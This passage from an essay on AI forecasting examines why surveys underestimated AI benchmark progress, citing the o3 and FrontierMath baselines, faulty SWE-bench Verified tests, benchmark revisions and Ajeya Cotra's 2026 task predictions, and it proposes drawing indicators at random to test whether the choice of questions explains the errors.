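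OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The timing created something close to an experiment. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered after. The combined median of 40% was close to the outcome of 40.7% because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. People were not assigned to the groups at random, but the higher baseline is the simplest explanation for a gap that large.

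A baseline can also be correct but out of date. If LEAP's 1.5-hour record for task length was three months old by 8 May, METR's fastest trend would have predicted about 3 hours by then, close to the actual result. A forecaster who treated the old record as the April level would have started her projection too low. It would be easy to show each record's date beside its value.

Benchmark flaws can raise or lower scores. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the cause, since it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which Epoch AI (September 2026) describes in *SWE-bench Verified*, found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except those would score about 84%, so the median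 forecast of 88% may have been almost impossible to reach. The audit also found that leading models had seen some problems in training, which can raise scores.

Other benchmarks changed while forecasters were waiting for the result:

- The maintainers of OSWorld replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025.
- The FrontierMath figure of 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, while the outcome was Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.
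- The RE-Bench outcome covers five of the seven tasks, and some strong models had no score at all.
- Epoch AI's June 2026 revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so later scores are not strictly comparable with those that LEAP's panel saw.

The same difficulty affects forecasts of when AI will match the best human forecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger cite the statistician Nate Silver's guess of 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two. FRI has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that FRI compares improving models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection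 is fair. Until FRI tests people and models on the same new questions, Cowen's forecast is hard to score.

The choice of questions remains the most troublesome explanation. Survey writers look for benchmarks that are hard, easy to score and currently of interest, and developers are likely to train their models for the same ones. Of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, progress fell short of the forecast only on the altered images, which test robustness rather than general capability. This is one case, but it is what we would expect if progress is fastest where developers compete.

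Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, makes a similar point about her own forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, giving five of them an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. By mid-August, with two AI models helping her judge, she counted two clear successes among the first five: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. AI had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the five she had given a 20% chance, she considered one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, beaten "in spirit", but organising a wedding was still far off.

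If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should succeed by December, so three or four successes by August is only slightly ahead of schedule. She estimates that progress has been 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She also says she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Many of the outcomes that matter to people who worry about losing influence to AI are, like a wedding, hard to specify.

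The present data can't show how much of the underestimation comes from this selection, because every exercise used questions chosen by judgment. To find out, a panel could list a few hundred published indicators of AI capability, spending, use and public opinion before looking at their recent growth, then draw twenty at random for its next survey. If the outcomes again fell mostly above the median forecasts, the cause would be the forecasters' own tendency to guess too low. If they fell evenly on both sides, much of the underestimation since 2021 would be due to choosing indicators that were about to improve.
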